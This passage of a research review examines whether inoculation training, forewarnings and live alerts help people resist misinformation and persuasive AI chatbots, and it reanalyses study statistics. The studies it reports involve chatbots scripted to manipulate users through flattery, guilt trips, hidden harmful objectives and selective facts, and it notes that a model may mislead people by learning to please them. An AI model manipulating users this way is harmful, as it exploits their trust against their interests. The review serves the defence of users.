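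For news, a hit means accepting a true item and a false alarm means accepting a false one. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity (*d′*, pronounced "d prime") and response bias (*c*):

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.80) is 0.842, because 80 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point. A higher *d′* means better discernment. *c* is negative when a person leans towards accepting items and positive when she leans towards rejecting them.

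Suppose people accept 80 per cent of true items and 40 per cent of false ones before training. Their *d′* is 0.842 − (−0.253), or about 1.10, and their *c* is −½ × (0.842 − 0.253), or about −0.29. The table compares two invented courses. The last column gives the total number of true items rejected and false items accepted among 1,000 items, 900 of them true.

| | True items accepted | False items accepted | *d′* | *c* | Mistakes per 1,000 items |
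|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 | 220 |
| After course A | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 | 205 |
| After course B | 65% | 25% | 1.06 | 0.14 | 340 |

Both courses reduce acceptance of false items equally, but only course A improves discernment (*d′*). Course B mostly increases distrust (*c*), and people make more mistakes after it than before. Course A also raises *c* a little, because people who accept fewer false items and just as many true ones accept fewer items overall. A rise in *c* is therefore harmful only if *d′* doesn't improve enough to make up for it.

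The simpler measure of discernment, which subtracts one average from the other, can fall even when people's ability to tell true from false hasn't changed. Before training, the gap between the two acceptance rates is 40 points. If people became more lenient and accepted 95 per cent of true items, while their *d′* stayed at 1.10, they would also accept 71 per cent of false ones, and the gap would shrink to 24 points.

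A weakness of *d′* is that its formula assumes people's impressions of true and false items follow bell curves of equal width. When people answer on a rating scale, researchers can avoid this assumption by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off on the scale. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment.

Most people already lean towards doubting news, and extra distrust would push them further that way. Pfänder and Altay combined 303 results from 67 papers with 194,438 participants. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the results, but in 203 they made more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news.

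### Conflicting evidence

Early studies of *Bad News* mainly reported that players trusted fake headlines less after the game. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used the curve method to reanalyse five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games made players more likely to call any item false but did not improve their discernment.

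Two experiments seemed to contradict this, but Seabrooke and colleagues find problems with both. In the first evaluation of *Bad News*, with about 14,000 players, discernment improved slightly (*d* = 0.17). But the researchers had invented the fake headlines, while the true ones had been widely reported. Players rated the true headlines close to the maximum even before the game. In the other experiment, with 1,002 people in India, discernment improved more (*d* = 0.45). But everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, and the second set may have been easier to judge.

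Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the Indian experiment with 150 people, half of whom saw the two sets in the opposite order. The area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Overall, distrust didn't change significantly either. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about 0.3, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

The best evidence for inoculation comes from Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more distrustful. Pooling so many people can reveal improvements too small to detect in a single experiment.

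Stafford finds this analysis fairly convincing but points out that all the data came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the group's experiments share a flaw, adding more of them doesn't correct it. For example, if the unreliable items had clear but unrealistic signs of being false, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news.

Another meta-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached the opposite conclusion. It covers 30 experiments with 30,530 people and includes other kinds of training as well as inoculation. Inoculation and media literacy lessons did not improve discernment, but made people more likely to judge items false. Paying people improved discernment without increasing distrust, so some mistakes probably came from lack of effort rather than lack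 of skill.

Stafford also cites a study by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that inoculation breeds distrust, but the study tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, not inoculation. It tried two versions of each on about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in false claims, but four also made people doubt true ones. Four versions had the same side effect in Poland, while none had a significant effect in Hong Kong. The American effects had disappeared a week later.

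The study is still relevant because inoculation begins with a similar warning. The warning alone may cause distrust, and discernment may come only from the explanation and practice that follow. If so, cutting a lesson down to little more than the warning would be a mistake.

The videos seem less likely than the game to cause distrust. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested videos on scapegoating, removing context and discrediting opponents with 19,735 people aged 45 or over. People who saw the 50-second scapegoating video rated scapegoating posts as slightly more manipulative (*d* = 0.11), while their ratings of neutral posts hardly changed (*d* = 0.02). None of the videos made people significantly more suspicious of the matching neutral posts. But people became only very slightly better at telling manipulative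 posts from neutral ones, with improvements of 0.08 for the scapegoating video and 0.10 for the one on missing context.

Results also vary between videos. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025) tested videos about three faulty forms of argument. Only the video on the straw man (attacking a distorted version of an opponent's view) improved discernment. The video on moving the goalposts (changing the standard of proof once someone has met it) seemed to make people distrust sound arguments as well.

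These studies suggest that a good video slightly improves people's ability to spot the technique it teaches, without making them much more distrustful. The evidence for *Bad News* is weaker. Most of the experiments tested people straight after training, and the effect fades without a refresher.

### Manipulative is not the same as false

Some of the disagreement is about what people are supposed to discern. In Roozenbeek and colleagues' tests, people did well if they trusted manipulative posts less than neutral ones, even though the manipulative posts were not always false. News readers usually also want to know whether a claim is true.

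Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, ran five studies with 7,286 people to test whether an inoculation video on emotional manipulation helped them recognise it and tell true headlines from false ones. They based the headlines on real examples of true and false stories, and added or removed emotional manipulation independently of whether the story was true. The video helped people recognise manipulation, but they got better at telling true headlines from false ones only when the researchers combined it with a prompt to think about accuracy. They improved because they believed more of the true headlines, so the combination made them less distrustful.

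Recognising a technique helps people spot falsehoods only if the technique is more common in false messages than in true ones. If half of all false headlines and half of all true ones use emotional language, a person who spots it every time learns nothing about which are true. Seabrooke and colleagues cite research showing that reputable newspapers also publish highly polarised coverage, although *Bad News* teaches polarisation as a sign of misinformation.

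Supporters of inoculation can reply that a true headline may still be manipulative, and that people benefit from noticing when someone is trying to make them angry. Teaching people to notice this is a reasonable aim, but if true headlines can be manipulative, a high score for spotting manipulation is not evidence that people hold more accurate beliefs.

It is also unclear how much some of these techniques persuade people. Nohlen (2026), in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, reports an experiment with 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland who had received no training. They read true and false statements about climate change, some of which used one of seven techniques. Overall, the techniques made people agree less with the statements, mainly the true ones.

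The effects depended on the technique. Name-calling and clichés that shut down discussion reduced agreement with true and false claims alike. Appeals to authority and false dichotomies raised agreement with false claims relative to true ones. Teaching people about name-calling warns them about something that already puts them off, and might make them less willing to believe a rude person who is right. Lessons on false dichotomies and misused authority look more useful. The false dichotomy video also produced the largest improvement in recognition of the technique in Roozenbeek and colleagues' experiments (*d* = 0.68).

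People may also fail to use the skill when nobody asks them to. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with a simulated feed. Inoculation made people engage less with emotional posts only when every post in the feed was artificial and designed for that task. Adding real tweets, or posts that used other techniques, seemed to remove the effect.

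Practice on honest examples may help. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* added exercises to *Bad News* and another game to tell players whether their judgements were right. This improved discernment, mainly because players got better at recognising real news. Seabrooke and colleagues consider the improvement too small to matter much in practice, but adding such exercises seems sensible for a game that otherwise gives players little practice in recognising reliable news.

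### A chatbot that lists facts

The most persuasive political chatbots work mainly by listing facts, which is not among the techniques covered in *Bad News* or the five videos. A chatbot can make a dozen claims in a calm tone without using scapegoats, insults or false choices. An inoculated reader would find no tricks in its reply, and might even take their absence as a sign of honesty, though nobody appears to have tested this.

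Distrust would protect a reader better than discernment would. Suppose a chatbot argues for a policy with 20 claims, of which 14 are true and 6 are false, close to the mix researchers estimated for the most persuasive chatbot in the experiments on British political issues. At the acceptance rates in the invented example, an untrained reader accepts 13.6 claims on average. Course A reduces this to 12.7 and course B to 10.6.

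If persuasion depends on how many claims people accept, course B protects them about three times as well as course A. But about two-thirds of the extra claims they reject after course B are true. Course B would look better in an experiment that measured only how far the chatbot moved people's opinions, even though the course made them worse at judging claims.

Inoculation looks more promising against a chatbot that uses pressure. Lessons on false dichotomies and emotional language could help people recognise false deadlines and appeals to fear, which a chatbot deployed to sell loans might well use.

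Flattery is harder to deal with because people seldom notice it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to use manipulative techniques. They flagged flattery and excessive agreement only 4 per cent of the time, but followed the chatbot's recommendation 77 per cent of the time when it used these techniques. They flagged claims to human feelings or experiences 14 per cent of the time, and still followed the recommendation 73 per cent of the time. *AI Watchdog* also points out that the evidence for inoculation comes mainly from static media. Unlike a headline, a chatbot can mix manipulation with useful help and require people to make decisions during a conversation.

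Biddlestone and colleagues' video on missing context is the existing lesson closest to the problem of one-sided facts. Their participants correctly identified this technique in 36 per cent of the posts that used it, compared with 58 per cent for discrediting. Missing context may be even harder to spot in a chatbot's replies. One of the posts described a photograph of a peaceful protest under a headline about a violent one, so readers could see the contradiction, but nothing on the screen would show them that a chatbot had left out the case against a loan.

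Komissarov proposes adapting inoculation to AI by letting learners experience a chatbot's failures in a safe setting, but acknowledges that nobody has tested the idea properly. Unlike a propagandist, a chatbot may mislead people without intending to, because it may just have learned to write replies that users like. Komissarov also suspects that learning to resist this takes longer practice than a short video allows.

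A lesson on one-sided facts could have the learner play the manipulator, as *Bad News* does. She receives ten true facts about a loan and has to sell it using any five of them. She then sees how a customer reacts to her five and to the five she left out. Next, she reads several chatbot replies, writes down what an opponent would add to each, and looks up whether the chatbot omitted anything important. Some replies should be balanced, and she should lose points for rejecting them.

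## What happens when trained or warned people talk to a persuasive AI?

Researchers have tested most of the lessons described so far with quizzes, headlines or set problems. Four papers from 2026 describe experiments in which people received help before or during a conversation with an AI that was trying to influence them. Some took a lesson and then talked to the AI without further help. Others read a forewarning, a short notice before the conversation that the AI may be trying to persuade them, or saw live warnings, which are alerts during the conversation. A live warning can protect people without teaching them anything, so its success is weak evidence that training works.

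### A lesson before the conversation

The most direct test of training used LLMimic, the tutorial on language models that Fan and colleagues built. The learner plays the part of a model in training for about 15 minutes. She first predicts the next word in a sentence, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of text. She then answers questions by imitating sample answers. Finally, she chooses between pairs of acceptable replies, trying to pick the one that a program trained on people's preferences would score higher. An on-screen counter shows how well she is doing.

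In the exercises on persuasion, the learner produces messages that use logic and credibility to encourage weight loss, and sees how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details. The idea is that people who understand how a model comes to write persuasive replies will judge them more critically.

Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three agents built on GPT-4o. The table shows how many did what the agent was meant to get them to do.

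| What the agent wanted | After the video | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to Save the Children | 41 of 54 (76%) | 36 of 52 (69%) |
| Money for no stated cause | 11 of 34 (32%) | 11 of 42 (26%) |
| A booking at a featured hotel | 27 of 45 (60%) | 21 of 47 (45%) |
| All three combined | 79 of 133 (59%) | 68 of 141 (48%) |

Fan and colleagues found that the tutorial cut the odds of persuasion by 42 per cent (*p* = .045) after adjusting for the scenario and people's backgrounds, although the share of people persuaded fell by only 11 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the tutorial could have cut the odds by anywhere from 1 to 66 per cent. No single scenario showed a significant effect.

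Part of the raw difference arose by chance, because more of the trained people got the agent that asked for money for no reason, and few people paid that agent. Comparing the groups within each scenario and averaging the results reduces the difference from 11 points to about 9. The experiment also had only 274 people. If the true difference were 11 points, a simple comparison of that many people would detect it less than half the time, and a reliable test would need about 620. Small experiments that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect, so a larger one would probably find a smaller difference.

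The tutorial reduced donations to a real charity (by 7 points) about as much as payments to an agent with no cause (by 6 points). Fan and colleagues accept that it may build resistance to honest and manipulative persuasion alike. They see some signs of discernment in the amounts people gave. On average, trained people who gave to the charity gave more than untrained donors ($72 against $63), while those who paid the other agent paid less ($43 against $61).

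The charity received an average of about $50 per trained person and $47 per untrained person, counting people who gave nothing. The dubious agent received about $11 and $20. If those figures are reliable, the tutorial protected people from the dubious request without reducing donations to the charity. But only 11 people in each group paid the dubious agent, and all the money was imaginary. The researchers told participants they would lose nothing and asked them to act as if the payments were real.

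It is also unclear what people learned. Trained people rated their knowledge of AI more highly, but not their ability to notice or prevent AI's influence on them. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the tutorial and the video. Neither the knowledge ratings nor the trust ratings explained why fewer trained people gave in. The role play may have helped in a way that the questionnaires did not measure, or the examples of persuasion may have produced the effect. If the examples did, a plain lesson on persuasion with no role play might work just as well, but Fan and colleagues did not test one.

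AI Watchdog, the experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a manipulative chatbot, also taught some of them about manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues divided the participants into five groups of 30. One group got no help. Another read a briefing that defined the five kinds of manipulation the chatbot would use, including flattery, favouring a brand and claiming human experiences. In a third group, people read the briefing and each wrote a manipulative message, much as players do in *Bad News*.

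The chatbot then made ten manipulative suggestions to each person. People with no help followed 71.7 per cent of them, those who read the briefing followed 60.0 per cent, and those who also wrote a message followed 59.3 per cent. Neither difference from the group with no help was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (*p* = .073 for both).

The results suggest that the briefing probably helped. An experiment with 30 people in a group can miss quite a large effect, but combining the two briefed groups and using the published averages gives a reduction of about 12 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 20. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not plan this comparison, and choosing it after seeing the results makes it weaker evidence. Writing a manipulative message made no visible difference.

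### A notice just before the conversation

A forewarning takes much less effort than a lesson. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a 57-word warning that takes about 15 seconds to read. It explains that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

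In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if the person started near the middle of the scale. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take.

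The general notice reduced the change in people's attitudes by 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment (*p* = .001) and by 3.2 points in the second (*p* = .053). In the second experiment, a notice that also stated the AI's side reduced the change by 3.5 points (*p* = .046), not detectably more than the general notice. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found, in a British experiment with 1,500 people, that disclosing an AI's persuasive intent reduced persuasion.

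Orchinik and Rand combined their two experiments and estimated that the warnings cut attitude change by 48 per cent, with a confidence interval of 37 to 60. The combined reduction in points was 2.1. This is a quarter of the 8.4 points that unwarned people moved on average, rather than about half, because each figure comes from a different weighted average across topics. The 8.4 is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. "About half" is a fair summary of the proportional reduction, but the reduction in points was small.

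The percentage may even be too low. When people answer the same question twice, extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle, and the AI usually pushed in that direction too. So some of the movement that Orchinik and Rand measured was probably not persuasion. Drift should affect warned and unwarned people equally, so it doesn't distort the difference between them. But if the AI's true effect was smaller than 8.4 points, the warnings removed a larger share of it.

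A harder problem is that people who have just read about manipulative AI may not want to admit that an AI changed their minds. In the first experiment, people also chose which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation. That choice had consequences, but it made up only a fifth of the score, and the second experiment relied on ratings alone.

The warnings did not significantly lower trust in generative AI as a whole (the estimated fall was 0.8 points out of 100). This is reassuring, but it doesn't show discernment, because someone can keep her opinion of AI in general and still discount everything a particular chatbot says. Suppose a chatbot corrects a false belief about vaccines and moves people 12 points towards the truth. If the notice halved that effect as well, they would move only 6 points. Orchinik and Rand tested only an AI instructed to persuade, and they name helpful persuasion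 as a subject for further research.

The notice may also work better in politics than in shopping. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books, a warning and "Sponsored" labels hardly reduced the share of people who chose a promoted book. Someone choosing a novel may have no preference to defend, whereas a person warned about a political chatbot already has an opinion.

A forewarning can help most when an AI sets out to argue with people. Velez and colleagues conclude from their field experiment that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect on their political views. If they are right, large-scale political persuasion would mostly be the kind that Orchinik and Rand tested.

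### Alerts during the conversation

The other two groups in the AI Watchdog experiment received no briefing. Instead, they saw a cartoon dog beside the chat window while a separate AI model checked each of the chatbot's replies. When this model detected manipulation, the dog barked and a message appeared with the name of the suspected technique and a prompt to think again. One group could dismiss the message, while the other had to type a response before continuing.

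The alerts that people could dismiss worked best. People who saw them followed 53.7 per cent of the manipulative suggestions, 18 percentage points less than people with no help (*p* = .004). In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price than the alternative. Half of the people with no help chose it, compared with 13 per cent of those who saw these alerts.

Making people type a response seemed to weaken the effect. People who had to type followed 63.0 per cent of the suggestions, which did not differ significantly from the rate in either the group with no help or the group with simple alerts. The researchers speculate that typing used up attention people needed to judge the reply, but they did not measure attention.

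The group with simple alerts followed about 6 points fewer suggestions than the briefed groups, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so this experiment doesn't show that alerts work better than briefings. Only the comparison with the group that got no help was statistically significant.

The alerts were also often wrong. Each person who could dismiss them saw about 13, and about 4 of those followed replies that the researchers had scripted to be honest. The compliance rate covers only the manipulative suggestions, so it can't show whether these false alarms led people to reject good advice.

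The largest effect in any of these experiments came from much more detailed alerts. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a topic of their choice. The AI had a hidden and harmful objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window and the rest used DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulation as it happens.

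After the AI's third reply, DISARM interrupts the conversation with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag on each manipulative reply shows whether it puts emotional, cognitive or social pressure on the user. Clicking on the reply highlights the manipulative words, names the tactic, explains how it may be affecting the user, and identifies the hidden motive behind it. A summary counts the tactics used so far.

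On a scale of 0 to 100, people with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the belief the AI was promoting, while people with DISARM moved 3.3 points. Given the size of the experiment and of the 12-point difference (*d* = 0.50), the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But DISARM had information that no real warning system would have. Before each reply, the AI wrote down its motive and the tactic it would use, and DISARM displayed this to the user. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would not publish these plans. Smith and colleagues also had a language model try to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but its judgements matched those of two human readers hardly better than chance. The readers themselves agreed only moderately with each other.

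The model behind the cartoon dog did much better, matching the researchers' script on about 80 per cent of replies. Its task was probably easier, since it looked for five scripted kinds of manipulation, while the AI in the DISARM experiment used 17 tactics and had instructions to be subtle. A tool for everyday use would have to detect unscripted manipulation, so DISARM's result is best read as an estimate of what accurate alerts could achieve if someone could produce them.

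Most of DISARM's effect may have come from its opening notice. Orchinik and Rand got a substantial effect from a notice alone, and Smith and colleagues had no group that saw only the notice. They also had no group that talked to an honest AI, so a person who stopped believing anything the chatbot said would have looked as well protected as one who weighed each reply.

### Noticing manipulation without resisting it

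People may recognise manipulation and still give in to it. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the broken boiler that a good mother would not let her children freeze. She may recognise the guilt trip and still take the loan, because the house is cold and she knows of no other way to pay. Recognising it gives her a reason to look for a better option, but she still has to find one before she can turn the loan down. If she already has the habit of comparing prices, she may get a cheaper quote from her credit union and refuse the loan without noticing the guilt trip.

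The simple alerts in AI Watchdog reduced compliance, but people who saw them flagged only 4.3 per cent of manipulative messages, compared with 3.7 per cent for people with no help. They also rated the amount of manipulation slightly lower when asked afterwards. The briefed groups flagged about 10 per cent. None of these differences was significant, but the group that saw simple alerts resisted manipulation best and showed no sign of recognising it better.

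Flagging is a poor measure of noticing because it required an extra click from people who were busy planning a trip. 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, but some of them may have noticed the flattery and not bothered to report it. But the ratings at the end required no extra effort during the task, and they didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

Participants who scored higher on a test of telling real news from fake flagged slightly more of the chatbot's manipulation (a correlation of 0.19), but followed its suggestions about as often as other participants. Those who trusted AI more followed the chatbot's suggestions more often (a correlation of 0.22). Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured both news judgement and trust in AI after the conversations, which may have affected the answers. They also cite an earlier shopping experiment in which people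 who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

DISARM made people more aware. Those who used it rated the AI as much less ethical (*d* = −0.85) and its advice as more biased (0.67), but their intention to follow the advice fell by less (−0.52). Even with tags marking the manipulative replies, they showed no resistance in 40.5 per cent of their messages.

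When people resisted, they usually disputed the AI's advice rather than its motives. Smith and colleagues sorted 1,927 messages from DISARM's users by type. In about 28 per cent, users disputed the AI's answers, for example by questioning the logic or describing circumstances the AI had left out. In another 24 per cent, they tried to change how it answered, mostly by asking for a more specific answer or another point of view. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5 per cent.

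People who went along with the AI in more of their messages moved further towards its objective (a correlation of 0.28), while those who more often disputed its advice moved slightly less (−0.13). This fits the earlier experiments in which arguing back protected people's opinions. But Smith and colleagues did not assign anyone to argue, and people who found the AI unconvincing from the start would have argued more anyway.

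People can notice a persuasion technique without resisting it, so testing whether they can name techniques is not enough to evaluate training. Many inoculation studies measure this kind of recognition, but a course could improve either recognition or decisions without improving the other. The safest check is to see what people do when an AI recommends something. A course should also teach people what to do once they notice a technique, such as asking for the opposing case or getting a second price.

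Alerts that help people resist a persuasive AI may also reassure them that it is safe to continue a conversation they ought to leave. Smith and colleagues call this risk a "protective honeypot". Their experiment required at least seven messages, so it couldn't show how many people would have left after the first alert. Leaving may be the best response for someone who has just learned that her adviser is working against her.

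### Does knowing about AI protect people?

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found that people who knew more about AI relied more on a persuasive chatbot, the opposite of what we would expect if understanding AI protected them. The researchers told 407 people in the United Kingdom about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants voted for or against this budget. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants voted again.

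More than half of those who had approved the budget now rejected it. Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with AI were more likely to reject it after the conversation, whatever their first vote (standardised coefficient of 0.176, *p* = .008). They did so even though they trusted the assistant's competence less.

Overconfidence is one possible explanation. People who feel they understand AI may also feel able to judge its arguments, and so be more willing to act on those they find convincing. Yazan and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

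The finding is a weak argument against teaching people about AI. Yazan and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with seven AI-related items, which measures confidence as much as knowledge. They cite other research that used objective tests and found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. Familiarity also had no significant link with the study's measure of persuasion, which was how much people's confidence in the experts fell. Because the researchers designed the story so that neither side was right, people who followed the assistant were not making a mistake.

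The finding undermines judging a course by how much people say they have learned. In the LLMimic experiment, too, people's ratings of their own AI knowledge did not predict whether the agent persuaded them. A school that surveyed its pupils after a lesson on AI could easily report success even if the lesson had not made any of them harder to persuade.

Yazan and colleagues also varied the assistant's manner. Some versions used praise and emojis, some related their explanations to the person's job or hobbies, and some did both. The plain version, which did neither, reduced confidence in the experts at least as much as any of these. A course that taught people to be wary of friendly chatbots would not have prepared them for the plain version.

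### Which results are evidence for training?

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test for a boost is to remove the intervention and see whether the improvement remains. The table applies this test to the experiments in this section. The effect sizes are not comparable, because each experiment used a different AI, task and measure.

| Help | Result without help | Result with help | Evidence for a skill people keep? |
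|---|---|---|---|
| LLMimic: 15-minute tutorial | AI persuaded 59% | AI persuaded 48% | Yes, but weak |
| AI Watchdog: advance briefing | People followed 72% of suggestions | 60% (59% if they also wrote an example) | Suggestive at best |
| Orchinik and Rand: 57-word notice, sometimes with the AI's side added | Attitudes moved about 8 points | About half the movement | Unknown; people had only just read it |
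| AI Watchdog: simple live alerts | People followed 72% of suggestions | 54% | No |
| DISARM: live explanations | Beliefs moved 15.3 points | 3.3 points | No |

LLMimic passes the first part of the test because its learners faced the AI without on-screen help, as did the people who read the AI Watchdog briefing. Aydin's three-minute lesson was also training, but no AI tried to persuade the people who took it. The direct evidence that training protects people from a persuasive AI is therefore one experiment with 274 people, whose result only just reached statistical significance, and a hint from 60 people who read a briefing.

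The evidence for forewarning is stronger, because it comes from two experiments with more than 3,000 people. Forewarning counts as training only if people remember it, so that someone who reads the notice today is still on her guard next month with a different chatbot. If she needs to read it before every conversation, the notice is a label that somebody has to provide.

Live warnings have the largest measured effects, but the software recognises the manipulation for the user. People might still learn from the warnings. Someone who has seen DISARM mark 20 appeals to guilt may spot the next one without help. Researchers could test this by switching the alerts off for a second conversation, but neither Smith and colleagues nor Poonsiriwong and colleagues did.

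A live warning also requires software that reads everything a person writes to a chatbot, including details about their health or debts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that such a tool should run on the user's own device, since the same data could reveal who is easiest to manipulate. Their prototype doesn't yet do this. If training works, people don't need such a tool and don't have to trust whoever runs it.

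Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest combining advance preparation with simple alerts, because the briefed groups flagged slightly more manipulation and the group with simple alerts resisted it best. Nobody in their experiment received both, so it is unknown whether the benefits would add up.

All four teams measured the effects in the same session as the help, usually within minutes. None of the papers reports a follow-up.

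## How long do the gains last, and do they carry over?

Someone who takes a course on AI persuasion may not encounter a persuasive chatbot until months later, and it may be promoting something the course didn't cover. Nobody appears to have tested trained people against a persuasive AI after such a delay, so the evidence on whether gains last and carry over comes from older kinds of training, which researchers tested with headlines, puzzles and business cases.

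### How quickly inoculation fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 Americans. One used a written message, one *Bad News*, and three a short video.

The written message dealt with a single topic, the scientific consensus on climate change and misinformation about it. Participants estimated what share of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming (the correct answer is 97 per cent). After reading a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, untrained people lowered their estimates from 84 to 80 per cent, while people who had read the message first raised theirs from 85 to 92 per cent. Because their estimates rose, the message probably worked partly by teaching them a fact, as well as by helping them resist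 the petition.

Compared with no training, the message had an effect of *d* = 0.74 when the petition came straight afterwards, 0.38 when it came 8 days later and 0.28 when it came 29 days later. A half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink by half, makes the two periods easier to compare:

half-life = days passed × ln 2 ÷ ln(earlier effect ÷ later effect)

First 8 days: 8 × 0.693 ÷ ln(0.739 ÷ 0.384) ≈ 8 days

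Next 21 days: 21 × 0.693 ÷ ln(0.384 ÷ 0.281) ≈ 47 days

The effect therefore faded fastest at the beginning. If it had kept halving every 8 days, only about 0.07 would have been left after 29 days, a quarter of the effect the researchers measured.

The second half-life is much less certain than the first. Maertens and colleagues measured different people at each delay, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two later effects overlap widely (0.21 to 0.56 and 0.09 to 0.47). The drop in the first week is clear, but the effect may have stopped fading after that. Nearly half the people due to return after a month also dropped out, and those who came back may have paid the most attention to begin with.

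The effect of *Bad News* faded faster, falling from 0.78 straight after the game to 0.24 after 9 days, and was not statistically significant at 9 or 29 days. The experiment had about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, so it may have missed a small remaining effect. It also measured only how unreliable people found manipulative posts, so part of the decline may have been a loss of general distrust, which would matter less than a loss of skill at spotting manipulation.

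In the last experiment, a 30-second video on emotional language improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones by 0.30, and the improvement was still 0.23 after 29 days. That gives a half-life of about 80 days, far longer than for the game. But everyone in this experiment had rated a set of posts straight after the video, which seems to have helped them remember it.

*Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) tested that explanation directly. Two days after watching a video, people who had been tested immediately after it were still better than untrained people at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (*d* = 0.42), but those who hadn't been tested were not (*d* = 0.01). A second experiment using a game had much the same result. Maertens and colleagues likewise conclude that, without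 a refresher or an early test, the video's effect lost significance within two weeks. The 80-day half-life therefore applies to people who practise after the video, which those who see it as an advertisement don't do.

| Lesson | Straight after | 8 or 9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with a refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
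| Video followed by a test | 0.30 | not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the refresher |

The table doesn't show that text is the best format, because the written message covered one topic while the game covered six techniques, and each experiment measured something different. Maertens and colleagues think the message's effect lasted because specific content is easier to remember and to recognise later. They cite another study in which the effect of text faded faster than that of a game when both taught techniques. Defence against AI persuasion calls for broad lessons because a chatbot can argue about anything, but people may forget broad lessons soonest.

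The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* is more optimistic, reporting that inoculation lasts at least a week, and three months or more with brief reminders. Part of the evidence comes from *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021), which compared *Bad News* with *Tetris* in three experiments with between 151 and 194 people each. The team later concluded that repeatedly testing the same people had itself strengthened the effect, so the 2025 experiments on text and the game tested each trained person only once after the lesson.

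### Memory or motivation?

If McGuire was right that inoculation works by motivating people to defend their views, the effect should fade as the motivation does. Maertens and colleagues compared this with a simpler explanation, that people forget the lesson. They gave participants a 12-question quiz on the lesson and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation.

In all three formats, quiz scores predicted lasting resistance better than motivation did. Motivation seemed to matter mainly because motivated people remembered more. Repeating the written message or playing a five-minute version of the game raised people's quiz scores weeks later but left their motivation unchanged.

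The last video experiment tried to separate the two by showing people different refreshers after 9 days. One explained again how to spot emotional manipulation but left out the warning. Another used dramatic music to warn people about manipulation, without explaining how it works. The third was the original video again. Twenty days later, the effect was 0.44 for people who saw the explanation, 0.26 for those who saw the warning, 0.25 for those who saw the original twice and 0.23 for those who got no refresher.

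This is good evidence for refreshers that explain, but weaker evidence against a role for motivation. The warning video didn't make people more motivated, so the experiment didn't test what added motivation would do.

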